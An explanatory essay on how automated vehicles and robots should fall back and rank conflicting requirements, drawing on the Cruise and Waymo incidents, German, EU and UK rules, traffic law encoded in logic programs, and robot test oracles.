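For automated vehicles, an acceptable stop is called a minimal risk condition. The March 2022 wording of *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to after a fallback, to reduce the risk of a collision. The right kind of stop depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. BSI's notes suggest that a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

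This definition doesn't limit the remaining risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should add a minimum requirement for the minimal risk condition. At level 3, a car may rely on a person to take over when its system reaches its limits. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not.

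In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which, unlike the earlier wording, does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. Smith had called the prospect of this change unfortunate. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

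According to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the guidance, cars must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. But SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place or require companies to report when a car stops in one. China's new national standard is more specific in one respect, requiring level 3 systems to be able to change lanes to reach a minimal risk condition if the person in the car fails to take over (GlobalAutoRegs). The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

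### How a stop affects other people

A car that stops in a car park would only annoy people, but one that stops in a motorway lane just past a bend could cause a crash. Suppose a driver behind, travelling at 30 m/s, first sees the stopped car from 80 m away and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver covers 45 m before starting to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² over the remaining 35 m reduces the speed only to about 18 m/s (66 km/h) before the crash.

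When a robot stops in a hospital, the danger is usually that it blocks the way. A robot 0.6 m wide that stops in the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide leaves 0.9 m on each side, which is too narrow for a bed 1 m wide. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.8 m and the bed can pass. The rule "stop if unsure" permits both positions, so the specification should also define where to stop.

A drone can't just stop in mid-air, because it needs power to stay up. If a drone with rotors switched them off at a height of 30 m, it would hit the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A drone with fixed wings can't hover, and one with rotors can hover only while its battery lasts. With four minutes of battery left and one minute needed to descend, it can wait at most three minutes for people below to move away.

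Engineers call a design fail-safe if it falls back to a harmless state when something breaks, and fail-operational if it keeps working. A drone has to be fail-operational at least until it lands. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) call for a standard process for moving from fail-safe to fail-operational designs. They also want developers to specify how a robot behaves once its autonomous operation is disabled.

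### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car moved about 20 feet (6 m) at 7 mph (11 km/h) with the woman pinned underneath, and said this had probably made her injuries worse (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

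Pulling over met the requirement to clear the road after a collision, which protects the car's passengers and the traffic behind, but it broke the more important requirement not to injure someone further. The requirements conflicted because staying put would have left the car in a traffic lane. Cruise had already designed its software to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The failure was in the condition for choosing between these fallbacks, because the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

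Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It updated the collision detection and reported that a car with the new version would have remained stationary. Cruise estimated that, before the update, the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month could expect one such collision every ten months to eight years.

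Engineers could guard against similar mistakes by making the car stay where it is by default after any collision. It would pull over only if its sensors gave good evidence that nobody was underneath or just in front of it. The drawback would be more cars standing in traffic after minor scrapes.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later took action against Cruise over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A recording that ended at the first stop would show a car braking hard in an emergency someone else had caused, and a test oracle might well pass that behaviour. The oracle can judge a fallback only if it has the car's trajectory up to its final stop.

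### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

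Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with the remaining 4 per cent. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops, not cars.

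Waiting satisfied the requirement not to enter a junction until it is safe to cross, but violated the requirement to keep the road open, especially for emergency vehicles. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way. Other cars obstructed fire crews and public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes many more went unrecorded.

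These reports peaked from 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers does not move a car that is already stuck. Where the cars stopped also mattered. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some failed to enter the junction and others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo also increased training for hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing problems, but declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, new California rules require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

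A car that waits ten seconds for an answer causes little trouble, but in San Francisco one event triggered the same fallback across a whole fleet. A specification written for a single car doesn't cover that. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company may need to free them in a particular order.

### Specifying reduced service

An engineer can specify several levels of reduced service instead of a single fallback. The specification ranks the operating modes and states the conditions for moving between them and the least acceptable service in each. The computer scientist John Knight and colleagues developed this idea in the early 2000s under the name "survivability specification", for information systems that society depends on. They also included probabilities, so that a system couldn't comply while spending most of its time in a poor mode.

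For a robotaxi in a power cut, an invented specification might look like this:

| Mode, best first | Enter when | Least acceptable service |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Signals are lit and sensors work | Complete the trip |
| Four-way stop | The signal is dark and the software is confident enough to cross | Cross within 30 seconds of the car's turn |
| Waiting for help | Confidence is too low to cross | Wait behind the stop line for at most 60 seconds |
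| Leaving traffic | No answer after 60 seconds, or more than 50 cars are waiting | Park outside the traffic lanes within 5 minutes |
| Stopped in lane | Moving could injure someone, or the car cannot drive | Turn on hazard lights; a crew arrives within 20 minutes |

The Cruise car should have been in the bottom mode, but its software put it in the mode above. The Waymo cars that stood at junctions in San Francisco for minutes were in the third mode, with no effective time limit. Marron and colleagues recommend that designers rank a robot's possible states by desirability in advance. They also recommend that the robot recognise when it has been in the same state before or when an action isn't working. A time limit in each mode is a simple way to do this.

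The conditions for returning to a better mode need to be stricter than the conditions for leaving it. If cars went back to waiting for help as soon as the number waiting fell to 50, the fleet could switch back and forth every few seconds. Requiring the number to fall below 10 would prevent this. Each car also needs its own 60-second timer, because the count reaches the cars over a network that a power cut may disable.

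A hospital robot could have a similar list: deliver at full speed, deliver slowly, wait against a wall, take the parcel back to base, and stop on the spot.

### How confident a car should be before it crosses

The most delicate condition in the table is the confidence below which a car asks for help. Suppose a fleet's cars arrive at dark signals 10,000 times during a power cut, and on 20 of those occasions crossing straight away would be dangerous. These invented figures show the effect of three settings, assuming that the remote workers never make a mistake:

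| Confidence needed to cross | Dangerous crossings | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 2,000 |

Raising the setting from 0.90 to 0.99 prevents five dangerous crossings and adds 350 needless requests, or 70 for each crossing prevented. Raising it again to 0.999 prevents two more and adds 1,600 requests, or 800 for each. If every answer takes ten seconds, 800 stops add up to a little over two hours of waiting. Many people would accept that delay to prevent one dangerous crossing.

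However, the answers may not stay that quick. Suppose the 10,000 arrivals are spread evenly over five hours and the remote workers can answer five requests a minute. At 0.99, they receive between one and two requests a minute and keep up easily. At 0.999, they receive nearly seven, so after an hour about 100 cars are waiting and the next one will wait about 20 minutes. If each wait is that long, 800 needless requests block lanes for a total of 267 hours. An ambulance may be behind one of those cars, so 0.999 could be more dangerous for the city than 0.99, even though it looks safer for a single car.

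Needless braking in moving traffic also endangers the driver behind. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for braking too hard. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that the agency closed the case after the recall and after Cruise presented data showing that hard braking had become less common.

A fleet operator can reduce requests by lowering the required confidence, which means accepting more unsafe crossings, or by giving the cars better information. A car told that the whole district has lost power has less reason to suspect that its camera has missed a lit signal, so it may be able to cross safely without asking. Waymo's regional blackout marking provides this information, but the company also wrote that its cars would cross "more decisively", which could describe either change. Its answers to the utilities commission about the power cut include the number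 of long stops but not the number of unsafe crossings. Regulators would need both to tell whether the cars had become better informed or just less cautious.

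## Who sets the priorities

If a company lowers the confidence its robotaxis need before crossing a dark junction, its passengers save time, but pedestrians bear part of the extra risk. Those pedestrians did not agree to the setting and may never use the service. The owner of a hospital delivery robot can at least discuss its priorities with the wards that depend on it. On public roads, it is less clear who should decide. Public authorities could fix the main priorities, manufacturers could choose them within an overall safety standard, or both could follow what the public or experts consider reasonable.

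### Priorities fixed by public authorities

Censi and colleagues, who developed rulebooks, want national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They think human safety belongs at the top, the ranking of all other groups of rules is open to discussion, and manufacturers can settle whatever the regulations leave open.

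One argument for this position is that a priority order in software decides every similar case for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver who swerves decides only one. Much of the risk also falls on people outside the car, who can't choose its software. A shared order would make cars easier to predict. If one company's cars leave the road to avoid a stopped vehicle and another's brake in their lane, a pedestrian on the verge can't know which to expect.

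But a public ranking could spread a mistake to every car in the country. If the law fixed the priority order that sent a car onto the grass at 20 m/s to avoid a collision at walking pace, no manufacturer could correct it alone. Regulators would also have to control the violation scores. Otherwise, a manufacturer could score every impact below 10 m/s as zero and still claim that avoiding collisions was its top priority.

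Supporters can reply that regulators could fix only the few priorities they are sure of, limit how manufacturers score violations of the ranked rules, and revise both as crash data come in. Censi and colleagues worked for a self-driving car company when they made their proposal. Companies have their own reason to want public priorities, because a manufacturer that followed them would have a better defence in court.

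### Discretion for manufacturers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the second position. It sets a general level of safety and leaves companies to decide how their cars meet it. The case for this approach is that good priorities depend partly on the machine. A car with a slow detector, for example, may need to give up more speed for safety than one with a fast detector. Censi and colleagues note that the lower-ranked rules in their rulebooks tend to be specific to a vehicle and its software. A regulator who judges results doesn't need to know these details, and companies can improve their designs without waiting for a new law.

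The weakness of an overall standard is that it can hide who gets hurt. Suppose careful human drivers cause 15 serious injuries per 100 million km, and two automated fleets each cause 10:

| Fleet | Passengers injured | People outside injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Both fleets are safer than human drivers, so both could pass. Customers would probably prefer fleet B, which would give competing companies a reason to build it. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* cites research in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants whatever the consequences.

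A regulator could set a separate limit for each group, such as at most five injuries to people outside the car. That would rule out fleet B and keep most of the flexibility, but the regulator would then have started to set priorities.

### What people consider reasonable

In *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2022), Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues treat the design of an automated driver as a social and policy question as well as an engineering one. *Reasons and Principles* builds on a related idea, meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to people's reasons for acting. This approach can cover everyday situations that neither legislators nor manufacturers thought of. It also matches how people drive, since each driver relies on others to behave roughly as expected.

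People may agree on priorities that are unacceptable. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, respondents tended to spare younger people over older ones. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the German government's ethics commission, rejects such choices. Asked in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he says it should not decide by age, sex or physical condition, because human dignity is inviolable.

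Those who favour public input could accept this as a limit and use people's judgements only for choices the law leaves open, such as how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. They could also have people compare trajectories instead of potential victims. But they would still have to decide whose judgements count. A panel of drivers may think a car passed a cyclist at a reasonable distance when most cyclists would disagree.

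### German rules on unavoidable harm

Germany has written some priorities into law. They follow the 2017 report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister had appointed. According to TUM, the commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, and spent ten months on the work. York University's *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarises the main points of the commission's 20 rules: protecting human life always comes first in a dangerous situation, and when an accident is unavoidable, a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

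The commission therefore ranked some requirements. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission did not rank one human life against another, because it thought choices between lives depend too much on the situation to standardise. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two statements leave it unclear what a car should do if it must hit either one person or three. The commission also held that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't, which resembles the limit on endangering bystanders suggested in the discussion of fault.

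In 2021, Germany's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act. The federal government had proposed the change in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation. The amended Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

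Under this ranking of life over property, a car should hit a parked van instead of a pedestrian. The ranking doesn't settle what a car should do when it must either hit a stopped vehicle or steer into a ditch, because both options endanger people. It also doesn't specify how small a risk to life must be before property damage matters. If engineers implemented the clause as a strict priority, a car would have to wreck a row of parked vehicles to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

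The Act also covers cases where the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It can then propose a manoeuvre, which only a human, the technical supervisor, can authorise. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry, for instance, may need permission to cross a solid line. As the power cut in San Francisco showed, a rule like this works only if enough people are available to answer requests.

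The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, governs how autonomous vehicles are approved and how companies operate them. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

### British, European and global rules

To pass the test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a self-driving vehicle must travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act doesn't rank these requirements, so it doesn't specify which takes priority when a car can avoid a hazard only by crossing a solid line. However, the word "low" shows that Parliament did not expect perfect compliance with traffic law.

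A statement of safety principles is supposed to provide more detail. The Act requires ministers to write these principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads become safer overall. Ministers must consult on the statement and lay it before Parliament. The government began asking for evidence on it in June 2025. At that time, it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

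"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reckless. But it describes a level of skill, and two drivers who have that skill may disagree about whether to brake or swerve. The principles could settle some of these cases, or they could just repeat the general standard.

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, mostly list what the driving system must be able to do, but they also set two limits on priorities. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it. Under the second limit, a manufacturer can either treat the two groups equally, as in Goodall's expected-harm formula, or rank people outside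 first, as in the four-rule order.

The table applies the German, EU and UK texts to three conflicts.

| If the car must choose between | German Road Traffic Act | EU regulation | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian and a parked van | Protect the pedestrian | Reduce the risk to road users | No specific rule |
| Its passengers and a pedestrian | No order | Passengers may not come first | No specific rule |
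| A child and an adult | Age may not count | Age may not count | No specific rule |

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 was not yet in force that October. Under the UN agreement on vehicle rules, countries have six months after formal notification to object. The regulation lists performance requirements and includes a general requirement that the system be free of unreasonable risk, but it does not set an order of priority. Manufacturers have to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

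Earlier UN guidelines, from 2023, used models of "competent and careful" drivers as benchmarks for situations such as another vehicle cutting in. *Reasons and Principles* points out that everyone benefits if the car responds well in these situations. The benchmarks can therefore show whether a car brakes early enough, but not whose interests it puts first.

ISO 39003, a 2023 international standard, gives guidance on ethical considerations in automated driving. It identifies what a company should consider when designing a car's decision process, but it doesn't prescribe a technical method or state which decisions are right. Two companies could therefore follow it and rank the same rules in opposite orders.

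### Turning traffic law into code

Traffic law already contains many requirements and some priorities, so engineers might hope to translate it directly into a specification. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, tried this with the UK Highway Code. They analysed all 307 rules, left out those that don't apply to automated cars (such as a warning about tinted glasses), and split others into parts, which produced 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language.

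The car sends the program its context (ordinary driving or an emergency), its beliefs about the situation and its intended actions. The program finds every rule whose conditions match and returns the rules' actions, labelled "must" if the law requires them and "should" if the Code only recommends them. These labels resemble hard and soft requirements.

Rule 226 concerns fog. Drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means below 100 m. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues encode the first part as:

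```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

The empty brackets mean that the rule applies whatever the car intends to do. A second rule requires the car to switch off its fog lights when visibility is clear.

Translating even this simple rule into a program changed it. The program recommends fog lights where the Code only permits them, so a car that follows all the program's advice will turn them on every time. The program also omits the 100 m figure, so another part of the car's software has to decide when visibility is "seriously reduced" and when it is "clear". If that software classes 120 m as neither, the car receives no instruction about its fog lights.

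Other terms are much harder to encode. The program requires every car to show consideration for others but doesn't define consideration, which Collenette and colleagues regard as a difficult problem outside the scope of their work. They simulated one driver that followed all the advice and another that followed only the "must" rules and otherwise drove as fast as it could. The second driver obeyed traffic lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic. Collenette and colleagues would fail it on a driving test for being inconsiderate. Many "should" rules evidently spell out what the vague "must" rules mean, so an engineer can't treat them all as optional.

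The Code also has an implicit hierarchy. A police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed this order but did not encode it, and their program doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict. They suggest that a "must" should normally beat a "should". This doesn't help when an officer waves a car through a red light, because obeying the officer and stopping at the light are both legal duties. They also observe that a driver may set aside nearly all the rules for a strong enough ethical reason, and leave that judgement to other software in the car.

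Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, looked more closely at exceptions. They encoded rules about junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people can read and a computer can run as Prolog. One of them, Rule 171, requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, then wait for a "safe gap". A camera can check whether a car stopped, but whether the gap was safe depends on the speed and distance of the other vehicles, and on how much braking their drivers should have to tolerate.

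Their simulation separates breaking a rule from deserving a penalty. A monitor, which stands in for a traffic camera, records a potential violation if a vehicle has a red light and isn't stopped. A validator then checks whether the vehicle had permission to proceed. An ambulance's violation counts as "mitigated", while an ordinary car's is "punishable". The monitor's rule doesn't include the vehicle's position, so a car still braking for the light would also trigger it unless the camera watches only the junction.

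This two-stage process works well for judging a drive afterwards but is less useful for deciding what to do. Human drivers can break a rule first and explain themselves later, as when someone speeds because of a medical emergency. Sartor and colleagues note that an automated vehicle's general behaviour has to be settled when it is built, and that at the highest levels of automation most of the liability falls on manufacturers or programmers. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a court to excuse a sensible violation. It has to predict which violations a court would excuse and write those exceptions into the specification.

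### A cyclist and a double yellow line

Good drivers sometimes break rules even when there is no emergency. *Reasons and Principles* examined one such case through interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. The researchers found them through their own networks and through referrals, so the group doesn't represent the profession or the public.

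The experts first answered open questions about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, compliance with the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. The experts then watched a video in which a car takes a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with a double yellow line, which cars may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but no legal passing zone is in sight.

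If the car would otherwise drive at 40 km/h, each kilometre behind the cyclist adds a minute and a half to the trip. That delay hardly matters if the next passing zone is 500 m away, but it matters if the zone is 10 km away.

The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts also volunteered what ought to happen. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected the car to pass, or thought the passenger would take over and pass. Only the law specialist clearly said that the car *should* stay behind. The paper cites six others in favour of passing, but it is inconsistent about one of them, whom it later describes as a supporter of strict rule-following.

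The experts disagreed mainly about the status of traffic law. Several treated it as a moral baseline that automated cars should visibly respect. Another thought that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, if driving more slowly would be more dangerous, but that it should obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers habitually ignore them. These views are compatible if a car may break the law only for safety, but it would then need to estimate the risk of each violation as it drives.

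Some disagreements came from different assumptions about the law. One expert expected the car to pass because British rules allow drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) in such a place. The cyclist travels at half the car's normal speed, so passing is legal if that speed is 30 km/h, which puts the cyclist at 15 km/h, but illegal if it is 40 km/h, which puts the cyclist at 20 km/h. The British rule writes a common-sense exception into the law that software can apply, but it makes the answer depend on a small difference in the cyclist's speed.

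*Reasons and Principles* proposes an order of priorities that puts safety above efficiency and comfort and makes legal compliance conditional. The evidence for this order is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from how the experts explained their answers. The paper also reports that experts who favoured passing presented their reasons as equally important. The researchers asked the experts to rank reasons later in the interview, but the paper leaves those results to future work.

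Putting safety first would not have settled the case, because experts used safety to support both choices. One thought the car should avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others thought a long queue behind a cyclist is also risky, because drivers grow impatient and the cyclist feels pressured. To apply the ranking, the car's engineers need to know how often each choice leads to a crash and how badly people are hurt.

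## Testing robots against ordered requirements

Once someone has set a robot's priorities, testers must check whether the robot follows them. They run the robot, record what happens, and use a test oracle to decide whether each run was acceptable. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding a good oracle the oracle problem. A sorted list of names is easy to check, but a robot's delivery is harder to judge. The robot's log may show that it reached the ward in nine minutes, opened its compartment and drove back. If the log doesn't record who took the parcel, testers can't determine whether the delivery succeeded, whichever oracle they use.

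*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) surveys 247 papers on robot testing. It explains that robots make the oracle problem worse because a robot can often complete a task in several ways, which makes it harder to distinguish correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour. Its running example is a restaurant robot that, in one test, must drive to Table 3 without hitting anything, never exceed 0.8 m/s, and stop within 0.3 m of the table. A test with only these conditions would fail a robot that briefly reached 0.81 m/s to get out of a waiter's way, but pass one that blocked the kitchen door for ten minutes before setting off.

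### Software crashes and fixed limits

The simplest oracle checks whether any of the robot's programs stopped unexpectedly. This misses many failures, because a robot can drive into a wall with all its programs running. Testers therefore add invariants, which are rules that must hold throughout a run, such as a speed limit. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) reports tests that fed robots altered messages. On one unmanned ground vehicle platform, 22 of the 27 bugs were found only through invariant checks.

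A robot can exceed a speed limit even if a check on each direction separately would pass it. If the limit is 1 m/s and a robot moves forwards at 0.8 m/s and sideways at 0.8 m/s, its actual speed is 1.13 m/s. Zizyte and colleagues found this kind of violation in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, during normal operation. In several systems, a speed command that was negative or not a number also led to a violation. The researchers warned the developers of an assistance robot that its arm could hit its body. The developers didn't fix the fault, and the arm later damaged its gripper beyond repair.

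Writing invariants takes time and knowledge of the robot. In 2020, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, tried to do without them. They recorded low-level activity during normal runs, such as how many instructions the software executed and which memory addresses it used. An algorithm grouped similar runs into clusters. Each new run $p$ then received an outlier score:

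$$\text{score}(p) = \min_i \frac{\text{distance from } p \text{ to the centre of cluster } i}{\text{average distance of cluster } i\text{'s own runs from its centre}}.$$

If the runs in a cluster are on average 4 units from its centre, a run 6 units away scores 1.5. If the average is 10 units, a run at the same distance scores 0.6. Any score above 1 raised an alarm. This threshold is strict because 1 is the average for the normal runs themselves, so some of them will exceed it.

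The team tested the method on two simulated robots. They ran only the route planner of BenchMark Bot, their own research system. Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, moved its arm through a demonstration called "disco dance". The team replaced values in recorded messages with extreme ones, such as −1 or the largest possible integer. They used hand-written invariants taken from the robots' documentation as an approximate ground truth for each run.

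| What the oracle monitors | BenchMark Bot: violations caught | BenchMark Bot: false share of alarms | Fetch: violations caught | Fetch: false share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software crashes | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Processor time and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Memory errors | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Instructions and memory addresses | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

If 100 Fetch runs broke an invariant, crash detection would find 6 of them (a sensitivity of 0.06). The best anomaly detector would find 50 (0.50), but it would raise about 67 alarms, about 17 of them false.

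The figures depend on how well the invariants capture real faults. Some of the "false" alarms on BenchMark Bot were real faults that the invariants didn't cover, in which bad map data could corrupt the robot's memory without crashing the software. The detector can also miss faults, because it monitors how the software runs and not the values it computes. For example, a program that calculates an illegal speed in the usual way looks normal to the detector.

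### Why unusual behaviour may be right

An anomaly detector finds rare behaviour, which may be acceptable. Cars rarely need to leave the road to avoid a stopped vehicle, but doing so can be the best option when the verge is empty. A detector trained on ordinary drives would probably raise an alarm at this manoeuvre.

Behaviour can also be common and wrong. A delivery robot that gives every parcel to whoever opens the door will look normal on every trip. Katz and colleagues found a milder case in BenchMark Bot, whose documentation required at least five messages a second but whose code aimed for one. They changed the invariant to match the code, because otherwise every normal run would have counted as faulty. A detector trained on normal runs could not have found this discrepancy.

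Labelled examples avoid part of the problem. In a 2022 study, Katz and colleagues trained a model on simulated ArduPilot runs that a simple oracle had labelled correct or erroneous based on where the vehicle went. They planted small bugs in the code, which produced 120 erroneous runs out of 1,778. The model caught 90 per cent of the erroneous runs, and 99 per cent of the runs it flagged were erroneous.

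That second figure would fall sharply in use. The researchers duplicated erroneous runs until they made up half of the data, and the results imply that the model wrongly flags about 0.9 per cent of correct runs. If only one run in 1,000 were erroneous, then in 100,000 runs the model would find 90 of the 100 erroneous ones and raise about 900 false alarms, so only 9 per cent of its alarms would be right. The model also needed data from nearly the whole run. With data from partway through, its accuracy was mostly between 50 and 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

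The model also learns the standard of the oracle that labelled its examples, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable before the model is trained. If the oracle checks only position, a vehicle that reaches the right places dangerously fast counts as correct.

### How researchers test robots

Chur and colleagues conclude that developers often base robot test cases on their experience instead of a systematic method. Their survey includes 43 papers on testing in simulation but only six on acceptance tests, which check whether the whole robot does what its users asked for. They found none on boundary value analysis, a standard software technique that tests values just below and above a limit. For the restaurant robot, that could mean commanding 0.79 and 0.81 m/s. The survey covers published research, so some companies may test more systematically than it suggests.

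Of these methods, acceptance tests are the closest to testing against a specification. *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems* (Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender, 2025) starts from the "given, when, then" format that software developers already use, which states a condition, an event and the outcome that must follow. It adds timing because a robot's requirements apply at different moments. For example, an object must be on the table before the robot picks it up and in the bin after the robot puts it down, and the arm must not hit the bin at any point in between.

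Their software turned such criteria into simulated tests of two robot arms, a Panda with a two-fingered gripper and a UR10 with a suction cup. Each arm had to move one of seven objects into one of two bins. Repeating each task ten times gave 140 runs for each combination of arm, bin height and object spacing, or 840 runs per arm. The Panda passed 427 runs (51 per cent) and the UR10 passed 329 (39 per cent).

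The two arms failed for different reasons. The movement software carried every object at a fixed height of 0.3 m, so objects hanging from the UR10's suction cup often struck a tall bin. Moving the bin more than 5 cm counted as a collision. The Panda's gripper tended to slip when objects lay close together, which sometimes made the arm jerk at abnormal speed. Some of these erratic runs still passed because the acceptance criteria didn't limit the arm's speed, though a person standing nearby might not have accepted them.

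The criteria were also unranked. A run failed if the arm knocked the bin or if the object ended up outside it, and both failures counted as equally serious. A tester who cares which requirement is violated needs an oracle that accounts for the priority order.

### Searching for broken rules

A tester can't try every situation, so researchers search for ones in which the robot fails, a method called falsification. Software picks the details of a situation, such as the vehicles' speeds and starting positions, simulates the run, and scores the result against the rules. It then uses the score to pick the next details, favouring ones that seem likely to cause worse violations.

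The search needs a single number to guide it, and Chang and colleagues use an error value, which is the sum of the weights of the rules that a run breaks. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules that rank below it. Their example rulebook has four rules, with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. The last two have the same weight because neither outranks the other. A run that breaks the top rule, which forbids collisions, and one of the bottom rules, which covers clearance to the right, has an error value of $8 + 1 = 9$.

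The four-rule order for the car on the country road gives weights of 8 for hitting people outside vehicles, 4 for hitting vehicles, 2 for leaving the drivable area and 1 for being on the wrong side:

| Option | Rules broken | Error value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Hits a vehicle | 4 |
| Steer onto the empty verge | Leaves the drivable area | 2 |
| Steer into the oncoming car | Hits a vehicle, wrong side | 4 + 1 = 5 |

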